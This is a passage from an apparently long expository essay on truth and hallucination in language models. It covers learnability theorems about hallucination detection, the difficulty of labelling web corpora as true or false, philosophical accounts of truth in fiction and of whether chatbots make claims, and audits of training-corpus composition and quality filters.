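*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) takes the opposite view, that hallucinations are an inevitable consequence of the Transformer design. It relies on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can learn every computable function that might represent the truth. But a model that cannot work out an answer does not have to give one, so the proof does not refute the example of the database and calculator.

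As with the ferry timetable, next-token training does little to encourage a model to abstain. In the birthday example, a model that answered "I don't know" about the 500 unfamiliar people would have a δ of 0.5, just like the reciting model, because that answer never appears in the source. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that give no credit for abstaining lead models to keep guessing after post-training, and they propose grading these tests differently.

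### With unlimited true examples

These bounds all concern a limited sample. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could work out from an endless supply of true examples. In his game, a teacher chooses a "language", meaning a set of allowed strings, from a list the learner knows. The teacher shows the allowed strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually show every one. After each string, the learner guesses the language but isn't told whether the guess is right. The learner wins if every guess from some point on is correct. The game can be applied to truth by treating each language as the complete set of true statements in one possible world.

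Suppose the strings are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and either all of them are allowed or all but one. The teacher holds back 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. A learner who can recognise "all but 1" must eventually guess it. The teacher then shows 1, holds back the next number that hasn't appeared, and waits for the learner to guess that this number is the missing one. If this goes on forever, the teacher shows every number, so the right answer is "all", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely many times. No amount of computing power helps, because the examples seen so far are always compatible with one missing number further on.

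The game becomes easy if the teacher goes through all the numbers and marks each as allowed or forbidden. The learner guesses "all" until a forbidden number turns up, and then knows the answer.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply this to checking a language model. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can test, for any statement, whether the model can produce it. It must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether everything the model can produce is true. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can do this for exactly those lists of languages on which a learner can win Gold's game.

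One direction of the proof is simple, since a detector that has identified the true set can compare the model's output with it. The other direction starts with a working detector, which is given each candidate language as if a model had produced it. The true examples eliminate any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector eliminates any that contains a false one. The first candidate left on the list is the true set, so a working detector makes identification possible.

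The paper's illustration of an impossible case appears to be wrong, though the theorem does not depend on it. The illustration uses the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner can identify the right set by guessing the multiples of the smallest number shown so far, because the smallest multiple of any number is the number itself.

Detection is always possible with negative examples, meaning statements explicitly marked as false. The detector flags the model as soon as it finds a statement marked false that the model can produce. If the model produces falsehoods, one of them will eventually appear among the examples. If it doesn't, the detector correctly never flags it, although nobody can be sure at any particular moment that no such falsehood will appear later. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector would need in practice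 and whether it could cope with mistakes in the labels.

Producing true statements is easier than checking for false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can always reach a point after which everything it produces is new and allowed. In the number game, the learner can skip the smallest number that hasn't appeared and say the next missing one. If a number is forbidden, it will eventually be the smallest one missing, and from then on the learner will always skip it. However, the learner also skips numbers that may be allowed.

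Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this trade-off is general. They ask for a generator that eventually produces no invalid strings but can produce every valid string it has not yet seen, a property they call breadth. If Gold's learner cannot succeed on a list of languages, no generator that writes one token at a time can do both. If one could, the learner could identify the language by checking which strings the generator can produce. They report, however, that Kleinberg and Wei later designed a method that eventually makes no errors and covers a non-trivial share of the valid strings.

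These results set a stricter standard than most users would, because a false statement with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing counts as much as one that appears every day. Kalai and Vempala observe that language models commonly give every string some probability, so nearly all of them fail this standard regardless of their training data. The singleton bound is more informative about how often a model will be wrong.

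The results about unlimited examples are more useful for showing what kind of information true examples lack. Negative examples remove the conflict between validity and breadth for every countable list of languages, and they also make detection possible. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to use human feedback in post-training, where people can mark a model's output as wrong. Ordinary web text rarely marks its false statements.

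## What could count as true in a mixed corpus

If explicit negative examples would help a learner so much, a developer could in principle pay people to mark every sentence in the corpus as true or false. The cost would be enormous, but it isn't the only obstacle. Here are six sentences of kinds that all occur in ordinary training text:

| Sentence | Kind | What a truth label would have to settle |
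|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Plain fact | Very little |
| Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. | Common misconception | Whether to go by medical evidence or by what people generally believe |
| "I was struck on the shoulder by a Jezail bullet." | Line from a novel | Whether the label is about the real world or the story |
| The last half hour drags. | Film review | Which film, and whether there is any fact here beyond the reviewer's reaction |
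| Barack Obama is the president of the United States. | True in 2015 | Whether to judge by the date of writing or the date of reading |
| A high minimum wage does not reduce employment. | Disputed claim in economics | How high, in which country, and which studies to believe |

In Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), the first Sherlock Holmes novel, the narrator, Dr Watson, recalls being hit in the shoulder by a bullet during a battle in Afghanistan. A later novel puts the wound in his leg.

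A labeller who sees only the sentence cannot answer most of these questions. The film's title may be three paragraphs earlier, and the page about Obama may have no date. The labeller could change the Obama sentence to "Barack Obama was the president of the United States on 1 June 2015", which stays true, but the model would still train on the original wording.

A truth label for a whole sentence is also hard to apply to a loss that scores individual tokens. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the words before "Sydney" could just as easily begin a true sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) likewise note in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that no token before "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can carry a truth value.

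They also argue that two labels are too few, and add "neither" for cases where a model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support a statement or its negation. This covers contested claims, vague claims, and claims about things absent from the training data, such as their test sentence "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses made-up names. But labeling a corpus this way would group the minimum wage dispute with the film review, even though more research might settle the dispute and won't settle whether the film drags.

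### Four standards and where they fail

The labellers would also need a rule for choosing the label. They could ask whether a sentence agrees with the world, whether most sources say it, whether it is consistent with statements they have already accepted, or whether qualified sources endorse it. Applied to the six sentences, these standards give the following results:

| Sentence | The world | Majority of sources | Consistency | Qualified sources |
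|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | True | True | True |
| Knuckles | False | True if most writers repeat it | Accepted, as little contradicts it | False |
| Watson's shoulder | False or neither | Depends on which novel people quote more | Accepted, unless the leg came first | The author supports both versions |
| Film review | Nothing to check | Depends on how many viewers agreed | Accepted | Critics differ |
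| Obama | False in 2026 | True if older pages outnumber newer ones | Depends on which president is already on the list | True in sources from 2015 |
| Minimum wage | Not known | Depends on which side writes more | Depends on which side came first | Economists differ |

Agreement with the world is the standard most people have in mind. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses it for a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false, even though it is correct within astrology. This works for the test because its questions are mostly about facts for which there is reliable public evidence. Applied to a whole corpus, the standard would count much of what novelists write as false, as if they had made mistakes.

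The standard also doesn't help a labeller find the answer. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) takes the common-sense view that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but someone still has to check whether snow is white, and people who check can disagree. Lin and colleagues gave an outside researcher 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7% of the questions. A second researcher answered 250 questions with internet access and about two minutes for each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that haste explains some of the disagreement. They had chosen and researched these questions themselves, and most of a corpus would be harder to label.

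The answer given by most sources could count as true. This needs no labeller, since a program can count the sources. Like next-token training, the method counts every copy of a duplicated page, but unlike next-token training, it discards the minority answer. A new discovery would count as false when first published, because everyone had previously written something else. For films, the majority verdict is a fair summary of taste, but treating it as the truth would make every dissenting review an error.

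Checking for consistency would catch the forum post about Sydney if the labeller had already accepted that Canberra is the capital. It is much weaker against an isolated mistake. The claim about knuckles contradicts hardly anything else that people accept, and it fits the plausible idea that joints wear out with use. Good novelists avoid contradictions, so a long, well-made novel would pass more easily than the accounts of two honest witnesses who remember an accident differently. The result also depends on which texts the labeller accepts first. Someone who started with astrology books could build a large, fairly consistent collection of falsehoods.

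Relying on qualified sources gives the best results on the six sentences, because doctors correct the popular belief about knuckles. But someone has to decide who is qualified on each subject, which is itself a judgement about who tends to be right. Qualified sources also go out of date. A White House page from 2015 is an excellent source for who was president then, but a labeller who trusts it without checking the date will get today's president wrong.

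A sensible labeller would probably use different standards for different kinds of text, checking encyclopedias, but not reviews, against evidence. The labeller would first have to identify the kind of text, and the wording of a sentence may not show that it comes from fiction.

### Truth in a story

Most readers would say Watson was wounded in the shoulder and would mark "his elbow" wrong, so there is a right answer of some sort, although Watson never existed. The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, explains this by supposing that such statements begin with an unspoken "in the Holmes stories". His account uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. A statement is true in the story if it holds in the worlds most like ours where somebody tells the story as fact and knows it to be fact. Watson therefore has two kidneys, although Conan Doyle never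 mentions them, because a world in which he lacked one would differ from ours for no reason.

Lewis also offers a second version, which compares these worlds with what the author's community believed instead of with the real world. Suppose a novelist lives in a town where everyone thinks knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and writes about a pianist who cracks her knuckles. Her joints are in no special danger under the first version, but they are under the second, so the misconception is true in the novel.

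The requirement that the teller knows the facts covers stories that match real events by coincidence. If there had really been an army doctor with exactly Watson's life, *A Study in Scarlet* would still be fiction, because Conan Doyle was not reporting on him. Whether a sentence is fiction thus depends on what the writer was doing. The same words could appear in a soldier's memoir, so a labeller would have to know where they came from.

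Watson's wound is a harder case, because one story places it in his shoulder and another in his leg. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) divides an inconsistent story into consistent parts. Lewis had earlier suggested that a statement is true in the story only if it is true in every part, which would leave the wound without a location. In the postscripts he prefers to count whatever is true in at least one part. Under this rule, it is true in the stories that the wound is in the shoulder and true that it is in the leg, but not true that Watson has wounds in both places, because he has only one wound. People normally combine true sentences to draw conclusions, but a labeller who followed this rule would mark as true some pairs of sentences that nobody could safely combine.

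Marking novels "true in the story" and otherwise ignoring them would also waste information. A novel set in London often mentions real streets and invented residents in the same sentence. Lewis points out that an author and readers may share an understanding that a story's general background is accurate, and that a story can make readers notice something they already had plenty of evidence for. But he warns that authors can be mistaken or abuse that understanding.

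### Avoiding negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a standard for what an AI system states, not for the text it learned from. This avoids many of the problems above, since nobody has to label Conan Doyle's stories as true or false. The system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

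Both halves of the definition allow for uncertainty about whether a statement is false. Evaluators often don't know, so they judge how likely it is to be false. How much risk is acceptable depends on the setting and on how confident the statement sounds, so even a claim that is more than 50% likely to be true can fail if the system presents it as certain. The system may also have been unable to tell, so evaluators consider what information it had and what AI systems of the time could understand, but not why it made the statement.

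The standard works better for the six sentences than a true/false label does. The sentence about Canberra meets it. A system that repeats the belief about knuckles as fact is negligent, because the medical evidence is easy to find. A system that can search today's news but names Obama as the current president is also negligent. If a system had only text from 2015, evaluators would have to ask whether it could have realised that time had passed. A system that says Watson's wound was in his shoulder is describing a book, which evaluators can check. There is little for evaluators to estimate in "The last half hour drags", but a system that said "I watched it last night" would be making a false claim.

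Evans and colleagues would count an unqualified claim about the minimum wage as negligent but allow a claim that mentions the disagreement. They would also let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They recognize that this could fill every answer with caveats, but expect users to prefer systems that use fewer. A system could also stick to claims that are easier to check, such as what surveys of economists have found. It could still pick its evidence selectively, so users would have to ask follow-up questions.

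Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead, meaning that a system states only what it believes. They rejected honesty as the sole requirement because it is unclear what an AI system believes, and because a system rewarded for both honesty and some useful falsehood might come to believe the falsehood.

Evans and colleagues call the procedure for deciding whether a statement is too likely to be false the "ground truth process". It could involve experts, a prediction market, a large group of volunteers as on Wikipedia, or other AI systems. The reference is then an institution's verdict, which can be wrong. They therefore want many verdicts to remain provisional, so that a mistaken one doesn't permanently deter AI systems from repeating a claim that may be true. Political interests might also capture the institution. Judging statements also becomes harder as AI improves, because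 evaluators need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging.

### Does a text predictor make claims at all?

Judging a model's statements assumes that it makes statements. Some philosophers doubt this, or think that truth is the wrong thing to expect from a machine that predicts text. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* recounts a 2024 claim by researchers at the University of Glasgow that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the sense made popular by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter in this sense doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar does care and tries to hide it.

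The Glasgow argument is that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing, human-like text. It is indifferent even when what it says is correct, since someone who bluffs well is often right. The loss formula supports part of this, because training on the forum post rewards "Sydney" exactly as it would have rewarded "Canberra" if the post had said that.

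Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the charge has implausible implications, and distinguishes several theories of what gives an artefact its function. If a model's function is whatever its training procedure optimised, a base model's function is to predict text. If function also depends on why people use a model and keep it running, giving correct answers may be part of a chatbot's function.

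Another objection is that something without attitudes cannot be indifferent. A more cautious definition, which doesn't mention attitudes, is that a machine bullshits when it answers a factual question without checking whether the answer is true. This definition keeps the most convincing part of the charge. It also means the fault can be fixed, since a system that looks up the ferry time before answering no longer commits it.

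Whichever definition is best, the charge doesn't show that a model's output can't be true or false. A printed ferry timetable has no concern for truth, but it is wrong if it lists the last ferry at 22:15 and the ferry leaves at 22:00. Someone at the ferry company presumably checked the timetable, while nobody checks most of a chatbot's sentences before users read them. This is a reason to trust chatbots less and to measure how often they are wrong. Keeping track of the truth may help a model predict text, so the training objective alone doesn't settle whether a model has learned to do it. Researchers have looked for signs of this inside models.

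On a different account, the model plays characters, and the characters make the claims. Every writer in the corpus had beliefs and purposes, and a model that infers them predicts the text better. When it completes a forum post with "Sydney", it produces what such a user would assert, much as an actor speaks a character's lines. On this view, a chatbot is a model playing a helpful assistant. The account explains why the same model can answer the same sum with 32 in an accountant's report and 22 on a pupil's worksheet.

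Characters can also lie. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is the best at everything. Dave's boasts are false in the song, and a listener who took them as true in the story would miss the joke. A model that plays a swindler well should likewise produce falsehoods, which would count as successes by the standard of prediction.

The best reply to the role-play account is that make-believe requires the audience to pretend too. In Lewis's description, the storyteller pretends to pass on information and the audience pretends to learn it. A passenger who asks a chatbot about the last ferry isn't pretending, and will miss the ferry if the answer is wrong, whether the model or its character made the claim. Defenders of the account can accept this, since it was never meant to excuse wrong answers. Playing a better character also has limited benefit,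 because a model can imitate a harbour master's manner perfectly and still have no information about tonight's ferry.

The most radical doubt is whether a model's words refer to anything. If "Canberra" in its output doesn't refer to the city, then "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is only a string of marks that readers take for a true statement about Australia. The argument is that meaning connects words with things outside language, and a model trained only on text gets only words. Similarly, someone who studied thousands of shipping bulletins in an unknown script could learn to predict which mark comes next, and even to write convincing new bulletins, without discovering that they are about ships.

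Philosophers who think a word's reference depends on its history have a good explanation of how a model's "Canberra" could refer to the city. Someone who has never been to Australia and thinks Canberra is a beach resort can still refer to the city and say something false about it, because they got the name through a chain of other people's uses that leads back to the city. A model's training text consists of such uses, so its "Canberra" may belong to the same chain. The chain for "Watson" leads back only to a character Conan Doyle invented, and the chain for "Staakess" only to the makers of a test.

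Critics can respond that a person joins the chain by intending to use the name as others do, and that a model may have no such intention. But an English sentence has a public meaning that doesn't depend on who or what produced it, which is how passengers can read a timetable that a computer printed. That meaning is enough to score a model's answers against the world, so an evaluator can mark "Sydney" wrong without knowing whether the model understands the answer.

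## What the training text contains

A model that learns frequencies is affected by how much of its corpus is fact and how much is fiction, opinion or error. Several groups have sorted open corpora by type of text, and one has labelled pages for correctness, but nobody appears to have published the share of statements that are false.

Audits of training text cover corpora that researchers have released, since companies rarely disclose what they train on. Most of this text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) provides some of the first documentation of a large web corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), and recommends that developers record what their filters removed as well as what they kept. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applies sixteen analyses to ten corpora, including C4 and RedPajama. It found that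 about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. It also found synthetic text, personal information and questions from tests used to evaluate models.

### Fact, fiction and opinion

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. They had a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B, label a sample of pages using each page's text and web address. They then trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to sort the whole corpus.

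Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections 8.3%. Knowledge articles, which include Wikipedia articles, made up 3.6%, and academic writing 2.7%. Creative writing, which covers stories, book chapters, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9%. A corpus that adds a collection of books to its web pages could contain much more fiction.

This scheme has no separate format for opinion. Blogs, comments and user reviews add up to 33%, but a blog post can be entirely factual, and a news article can contain opinion.

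Linguists sort text by register, meaning the situation and purpose it was written for. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, give the amount of text per register in the English part of HPLT v2, a large web collection:

| Register | Typical content | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
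| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Machine-translated pages | 306 |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Informational text is about 24% of this total, narrative 19% and opinion 15%. These shares are rough because a page can have several labels or none. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which documents the collection, puts informational text at 27.1%. Much of the narrative text is news, so the narrative share does not show how much fiction the collection contains.

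The two schemes differ widely on informational text because they define it differently. In one, any page that describes a thing or a person can count as informational description, while in the other, a knowledge article has to be neutral in style and come from a moderated platform or a reputable publisher. Neither definition requires the page to be correct, so an encyclopedia article that gives the wrong capital for Australia would count as informational in both.

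Four ordinary web users labelled each page in an earlier and much smaller collection, the Corpus of Online Registers of English. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) puts its size at nearly 50,000 texts. About 20% are opinion blogs, reviews, advice, sermons or other opinion, and 272 texts, or about 0.5%, are short stories.

All these shares depend on judgements that are often uncertain. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) points out that some pages fit no single register, or none at all, and that people who label registers agree relatively little. Wettig and colleagues compared their small model with the large one only on the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. The two matched on 91.8% of those pages, and on 80.5% for the worst format. Neither model was compared with people. The models disagreed on about 8% of the pages compared, which is about four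 times the 1.9% share of creative writing, so that share could be far off even if the overall picture is right.

### A label for correctness

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to labelling a corpus for truth. It labels each of its 23.6 billion web pages, or 24 trillion tokens, in twelve categories. One category, "technical correctness", has five levels from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct" and an "indeterminate" option for pages with too little context. The language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labelled 104.6 million pages. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on a sample of these labels, then labelled the full collection.

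To check the labels, Hojel and colleagues compared them with the answers of two other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random pages. They measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the share of pages on which two judges agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 for a page's broad subject but 0.52 for correctness, its lowest score in any category. The measure is also lenient, because each judge can give two labels and one label in common counts as agreement.

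The small model scored 0.72 on correctness, higher than the model it learned from. Part of the difference may come from how the labels are distributed, because the agreement expected by chance rises when most pages receive the same few labels. On science and technology pages, the small model's raw agreement with the reference models was 94%, compared with 77% for its teacher, but the agreement expected by chance was also higher, at 78% compared with 55%.

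Six people also labelled 1,150 pages, but only for subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and educational level. Agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people. The two models agreed with each other most, at 0.81. Hojel and colleagues use this to justify using language models as the reference. The argument is reasonable for a page's subject but weaker for its correctness, because models trained on similar text may share a misconception. If both models have learned that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, both will label a page that says so as correct.

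Because the label "technically flawed" is a language model's rating of a whole page, counting the pages with that label would not show how many of their statements are false.

### How a quality filter labels text

Developers usually discard most of the text they collect. Hojel and colleagues report how many pages were left after each step of their pipeline:

| Step | Pages left (billions) |
|---|---|
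| Raw text from 101 Common Crawl snapshots | 248.4 |
| Remove exact duplicates within each snapshot | 168.7 |
| Remove exact duplicates across snapshots | 91.7 |
| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 70.5 |
| Remove pages in other languages than English | 34.8 |
| Remove pages that fail simple quality rules | 23.6 |

The quality rules reject, for example, pages with fewer than 50 words or too many repeated phrases. Pages that look like mathematics or code are exempt from some of the rules. A program can apply all the rules by counting, and none of them tests whether what a page says is correct.

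Many developers then add a classifier that scores each page for quality. One example is DCLM-baseline, a widely used corpus of 3.6 trillion tokens. Its developers first removed duplicates and applied simple rules. They then took examples of good text for the classifier from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Wettig and colleagues describe these examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4.

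The developers trained a simple classifier to recognise text that resembles these examples. It scores a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

Filtering pages with a classifier is a form of labelling, although nobody marked individual statements. Someone chose which texts were good examples, and the classifier applied that choice to every page. Next-token training then takes its targets only from the pages that passed. Suppose two pages about where Australia's parliament meets are identical except that one names Canberra and the other Sydney. The classifier would give them almost the same score, because they differ in only a few word pairs.

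In FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, quality means educational value. Its developers used Llama-3-70B to rate web pages for educational value and trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. A factual error might lower a page's rating, but the rating is meant to measure how educational the page is.

Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to their 200-billion-token corpus and kept the highest-scoring pages, about 30 billion tokens in each case. The shares of the formats changed as follows:

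| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Both filters remove many product pages and increase the share of knowledge articles. But the FineWeb-Edu filter cuts the share of creative writing by about a third, while the DCLM filter nearly triples it. Text that passes the DCLM filter therefore contains almost as much creative writing as knowledge articles.

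### Do the filters select accurate text?

The FineWeb-Edu quality filter improves test scores mostly by selecting more pages of certain kinds, such as scientific articles, so the accuracy of individual pages can explain little of the gain. Wettig and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. The model trained without a quality filter averaged 51.6% on nine multiple-choice tests, and the model trained with the FineWeb-Edu filter averaged 54.2%. For a third model, they copied only the filter's mixture of topics and formats and picked pages at random within each kind. This model averaged 53.8%, which is 84% of the gain.

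The same procedure recovered only 35% of the gain from the DCLM filter. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the filter may detect features their categories miss, such as misspellings or factual errors. But nobody has shown that it detects factual errors, and selecting clear explanations in the style of GPT-4 could produce the same gain.

Filtering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the loss on held-out pages from the unfiltered corpus by about 0.19 nats per token. This is expected because the filter changes the distribution of the training text.

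Hojel and colleagues continued training a model with 2.3 billion parameters on medical pages that their labels rated "highly correct" or better and that also passed checks on reasoning and page type. It scored 29.5% on a set of medical exam questions, where guessing gives about 25%. A model that continued training on general web text scored about the same (31.0%). When they also required the medical pages to pass the DCLM filter, which selects for style, the score rose to 39.2%. Selecting for labelled correctness therefore brought no visible benefit on this test until they added the style filter. The comparison doesn't isolate correctness, and the labels may be poor, but it shows that a test score can rise for reasons unrelated to whether the training text is true.

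Myntti and colleagues give another reason not to treat a text's usefulness for training as a measure of its accuracy. They trained a separate model on each register and tested them all on common-sense and science questions. The model trained on opinion, which includes reviews and sermons, came fourth, while the one trained on news did much worse. General explanations and everyday reasoning help a model do well on these tests, and news reports contain less of both, so the result doesn't show that opinion is more accurate than journalism.

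Which text counts as high quality depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues searched separately for the best training mixture for two tests. Compared with the original corpus, the mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions, contained 6.4 times as much science and technology text, while the mixture for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, contained about half as much. The examples of good text also reflect the people who chose them. Myntti and colleagues cite evidence, including a 2022 paper by Gururangan and others, that such examples can favour particular kinds of language, topics or social groups.

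### Facts that go out of date

Outdated statements like the one about Barack Obama accumulate when a corpus spans many years. The 101 snapshots in *Essential-Web v1.0* run from 2013 to 2024, when the United States had three presidents, Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. An unchanged page from 2018 that names Trump as president was right when it appeared, wrong in 2022 and right again in 2026. The date of a snapshot doesn't establish when a page was accurate, because the crawler may collect a page years after its author wrote it.

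Removing duplicates can add to the problem. The pipeline removes exact copies across all snapshots, but it removes near-duplicates only within a single snapshot. If an editor changes only "Obama" to "Trump" in a long encyclopedia article, the old and new versions are not exact copies, so both can stay in the corpus. An article that changes between every crawl could appear up to 101 times, while an unchanged one appears once. The corpus is therefore likely to contain the most outdated versions on subjects where facts change most often.

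A model can distinguish the versions only when a page contains a date or other clues to its age. None of these audits estimates how many statements in a corpus are outdated.

### Text that machines wrote

Myntti and colleagues list 306 billion tokens as machine translation, about 11% of the total across registers. This is the clearest figure for machine-written text in these corpora. It comes from a classifier trained on pages that people had labelled by register. The classifier has to rely on how a page reads, so it probably misses fluent translations and may flag clumsy human writing.

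That figure does not measure how much text chatbots have written. The categories of *Essential-Web v1.0* include "machine-generated" pages, but the examples are garbled text and "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin designers use to fill a layout. A fluent article written by a chatbot would probably be classified as reference material or a blog post.

Wettig and colleagues took their pages from a pool whose last snapshot dates from the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, so their format shares describe a web written before chatbots were in wide use. *Essential-Web v1.0* also includes snapshots from 2023 and most of 2024, when chatbot text was spreading, but its categories don't separate that text from the rest.

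Quality filters could increase the share of machine-written text. The DCLM classifier learned from examples that were mostly GPT-4 conversations, so it would probably give high scores to web pages that chatbots wrote in the same style. Developers also add machine-written text on purpose, for instance by having a model rewrite mathematics pages.

### The share of false statements

Estimating the missing figure, the share of factual claims in a corpus that are false, would not require an enormous sample. If the share were about 5%, a random sample of roughly 1,800 claims from different pages would estimate it to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20. At half an hour per claim, one person could check them in about half a year.

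Making the checks accurate enough is harder. Someone would first have to decide which sentences make factual claims and which date to judge them by. Checkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked 6% of true claims as false, which is close to the rate of disagreement over the TruthfulQA questions, a corpus with no false claims would appear to have a 6% error rate.

Researchers could test whether a quality filter makes a corpus more accurate by checking claims from the corpus before and after filtering. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of false claims from 5% to 4%, they would need to check about 6,700 claims from each version. They would need to apply the same rules to both versions, without knowing which one a claim came from.

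## Experiments with corpora that contradict themselves

Researchers can build small corpora in which they know which statements are false, rather than checking a real corpus claim by claim. They write some statements correctly and others incorrectly, train a model on the mixture, and check whether it gives higher probability to the correct or the incorrect versions.

### Classifiers and random labels

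Image classifiers can learn well despite many wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) started with correctly labelled images and added copies with randomly chosen labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, their best network identified 91% of new handwritten digits. With 10 random labels for every correct one, another network identified 85% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection.

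This works because random labels favour no particular wrong answer. With ten digits, about one random label in ten is correct by chance. Of the 101 labels for an image of a 7, about 11 are "7" and about 10 are each of the other digits, so the correct label is still the most common by a small margin. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel out when the training program averages over many examples, leaving a small push towards the right answer.

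Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If there are K classes, fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the incorrect classes, certain networks approach the best possible classifier as the data grow. For ten digits the limit is 90%, the point at which a digit's correct label is only as common as each of the nine wrong ones.

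Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors towards particular wrong labels. The networks still did well until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. Networks also needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. These results cover only accidental errors and may not hold if somebody chooses the wrong labels to mislead.

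### The top choice and the whole spread

The same tolerance does not carry over directly to language models. When a digit classifier trained with cross-entropy sees a 7, it gets its lowest loss by giving "7" a probability of only about 11%, the share of labels for that image that are "7". This is enough for a classifier, which outputs only its top choice. A language model that picks tokens at random according to its probabilities would write "7" only about one time in nine.

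Developers can narrow this gap with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks tokens according to the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a low temperature can make a model better than its source. If an expert answers at random some of the time and correctly otherwise, a model that matches the expert's answers will outperform the expert at a low enough temperature.

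In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated writers who each knew some facts about invented people and places and made independent errors about the rest. They then fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on what these writers wrote. With 100 writers who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single writer. For a typical fact, about 20 writers gave the right answer, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones.

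Abreu and colleagues note that a majority vote fails when people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions, as they often do. Their result also doesn't show whether training favors true answers for any reason other than their frequency. A model that reproduced the counts exactly, giving the right answer a probability of 20%, could do just as well under greedy decoding.

### Each problem solved twice

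*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether models give correct answers a higher probability than those answers' share of the corpus. The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its evidence comes from computer-generated mathematics.

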